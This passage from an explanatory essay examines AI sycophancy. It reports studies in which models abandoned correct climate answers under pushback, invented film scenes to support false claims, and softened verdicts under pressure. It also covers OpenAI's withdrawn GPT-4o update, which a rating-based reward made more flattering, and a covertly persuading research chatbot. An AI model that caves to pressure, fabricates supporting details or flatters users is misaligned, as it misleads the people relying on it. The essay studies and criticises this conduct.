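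When a model had affirmed a falsehood, the researchers also showed it that reply in a new conversation. Kelley, writing for the University of Arizona, reports that four of the models corrected every error, so they could apparently recognize their mistakes outside the original conversation. The resident could try this by pasting an agreeable reply into a new chat, but the check isn't dependable, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four errors.

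All seven models are now old, and nobody's pride or safety depends on whether fungi are plants. Real users also give reasons instead of repeating one sentence 50 times, and those reasons might make a model concede sooner or give it something specific to answer.

UNESCO and University College London presented a more worrying result at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. The researchers first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and then supplied invented evidence. Every model eventually abandoned some of its correct answers, and a few denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming.

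Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If those changes caused the fall in accuracy, simple disagreement accounts for roughly 25 to 28 points of it. A reply like "I don't think that's right" contains no new information about the climate, so it gives a model less reason to change its answer than invented evidence, which the model may be unable to check. Still, the models seem to have kept to about two-thirds of their correct answers throughout.

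The models tested on climate claims gave in to pressure early, while ChatGPT 3.5 gave in gradually. The claims may explain part of the difference, since a model's training data probably contains far more confident disagreement about the climate than about fungi. The studies also used different models and styles of pressure, so they don't show how long assistants in general will resist.

### Details on request

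Assistants under pressure can invent support for a false claim as well as agree with it. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an experiment in which researchers nudged models to accept false claims about films and novels. When a user insisted that a film contained a reference to Hitler, some models invented a scene and added accurate historical details. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who worked on the study, says that a model can recognize a claim as false and still "affirm and elaborate on it" under persistent nudging.

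Of these tests, this one comes closest to covering the fourth part of a validating reply, supporting material. If the resident insists that the owners met a state official in March, an assistant that behaves this way might invent the restaurant where they met and the agenda. Real details, such as the official's correct title, would make the invented meeting more convincing.

One of the researchers writes in The Laconia Daily Sun that Claude resisted pressure best, Grok and ChatGPT did nearly as well, and Gemini and DeepSeek did worse. Grok had been the most troubling system in the Queensland audit, so a ranking from one kind of test may not hold for another. The researcher points out that films and novels are self-contained, and that models might respond differently to pressure about the wider world.

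### Newer models

Few audits cover the current models. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes an informal test of GPT-6 that the podcaster Mikah Sargent ran in November 2026. He asked it for the capital of Australia and whether 51 is a prime number, then told it three times in each chat that its correct answer was wrong. It kept its answer every time, and told him, "I don't want to mislead you just to agree with you".

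Sargent then invented a quarrel in which Alex cancels on Jordan's birthday dinner an hour beforehand to finish some work. GPT-6 blamed Alex whether the user appeared to be Alex or Jordan. But when "Alex" questioned the verdict and added that other people had said it wasn't his fault, GPT-6 said Alex was "only slightly" more in the wrong, even though he had given no new facts about the dinner.

This evidence comes from one person and a handful of chats, but the quarrel resembles the hospital theory more than a question about the capital of Australia does. No reference book would show whether the owners made a deal. An assistant can therefore move from "there's no evidence of that" to "it's possible" to "your suspicion is hard to dismiss" without saying anything an auditor could mark as false. Audits that count false statements would miss this kind of retreat, which may be the kind that users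 with conspiracy theories get most often.

The same article describes a study by Tianyu Jiang, of the University of Cincinnati, and colleagues at Texas A&M, in which an AI played a user who kept insisting on something false for up to 25 turns. By the later turns, the assistants had given in to the user in more of the conversations. The university adds that companies have since made substantial changes to reduce sycophancy, and GPT-6's refusal to change its answer about Canberra is consistent with that. But the climate results are just as recent, so assistants are still sometimes sycophantic.

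### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of an assistant becoming too agreeable began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI has said the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI said that the update flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, which would cover at least three of the four parts of a validating reply. It explained that several changes had together weakened a reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI acknowledged "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

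The arithmetic of Shapira and colleagues shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose that one training signal favors agreement by 0.1 and another penalizes it by 0.1, so they cancel out. A developer adds user ratings that favor agreement by a further 0.1, and other changes halve the penalty. Agreement now has an advantage of 0.15. With training as strong as in the earlier example (β = 5), a model that used to agree with a false claim half the time would agree about 68% of the time. (OpenAI hasn't published the real figures.)

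OpenAI also said that its usual tests had looked good and that the users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. The episode is good evidence that ordinary users can reward agreement and that a company can miss the result, but nobody measured the update's effect on conspiracy beliefs.

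### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. According to TWiT.tv, OpenAI uses its Model Spec to tell the model not to change a factual answer just to agree with the user, and to give thoughtful, constructive feedback on subjective questions. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

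These rules work best for agreement and praise. If the resident says there was a deal, neither company wants its assistant to agree just to please him. If he asks how good his research is, both want the assistant to assess it honestly. The rules are harder to apply when the facts are unknown. An assistant that doesn't know whether there was a deal has no correct answer to keep to, and it could easily mistake giving in to him for keeping an open mind.

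Neither company forbids sympathy, which seems right, since the resident's anger about a distant emergency room makes sense even if there was no plot. But making a model more sympathetic may also make it less accurate. Models trained only for warmth began making more factual errors, so a developer who sensibly allows sympathy can still end up breaking the rule about facts.

Supporting material is the hardest part for rules to cover. A list of real towns where a developer bought land after a hospital closed contains no false statement and no flattery. Anthropic's constitution comes closest to ruling it out, because it treats false impressions that Claude deliberately creates through selective framing as deception. OpenAI's Model Spec also warns against selective emphasis, but mainly when the model uses it to steer users towards its own agenda. Neither clearly covers the resident's case. If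 he asks for towns where this happened, he has made the selection himself, and the assistant can honestly say that it gave him what he wanted. A rule aimed at his problem would have the assistant add, unasked, how many hospitals closed without such a purchase.

Written rules describe how an assistant is meant to behave, but it may not always follow them. In Sargent's chats, GPT-6 mostly followed the Model Spec, but it softened its verdict under pressure from "Alex", which comes close to changing an answer in order to agree.

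### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Nearly all the experiments on persuasion measure the effect of a single conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed 3,160 people for much longer. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up
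- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, about a tenfold difference. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a persuasive conversation.

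This does not show that months with an agreeable assistant are harmless. The covert chatbot could make its argument only when people mentioned an economic policy, which most people seldom do. Someone who chatted every day for eight weeks, with the policy coming up in one conversation out of twenty, would meet the argument about three times. The resident opens his assistant to discuss the hospital, and if he does so every evening, he will have 56 conversations about it in the same period.

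The covert chatbot also differed in that it argued against what people already thought, whereas an agreeable assistant supports it. The researchers' reassurance that nobody has to sit through open persuasion doesn't help someone who seeks it out. A believer can have the equivalent of the 21-point conversation whenever he likes, with an assistant that agrees with him.

The result may be more discouraging for debunking. If assistants challenged conspiracy theories only subtly, when the subject came up, the effect might be as small as it was for economic policy. The large effects came from conversations in which researchers had arranged for the model to argue. Outside a study, believers would have to choose such a conversation themselves, and those most attached to a theory seem least likely to do so.

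Some evidence suggests that supporting people's existing opinions does little to strengthen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which researchers instructed a model either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views on subjects such as housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken these views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that the model could make people more confident. Rathje and colleagues did find a small increase in confidence with a sycophantic chatbot. So the resident may well be about as confident after an evening of agreement as he was before.

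The assistant may still have affected the resident if he would otherwise have changed his mind. The survey of Australians and New Zealanders found that some people drifted out of conspiracy beliefs over seven months. They may lose interest, hear something that doesn't fit, or notice that a friend is unconvinced. An assistant that explains away each awkward fact could prevent this without raising the resident's belief above 70. To detect the effect, researchers would have to follow two groups of believers for months, one with an agreeable assistant and one with an ordinary one, and count how many in each group gave up their theory.
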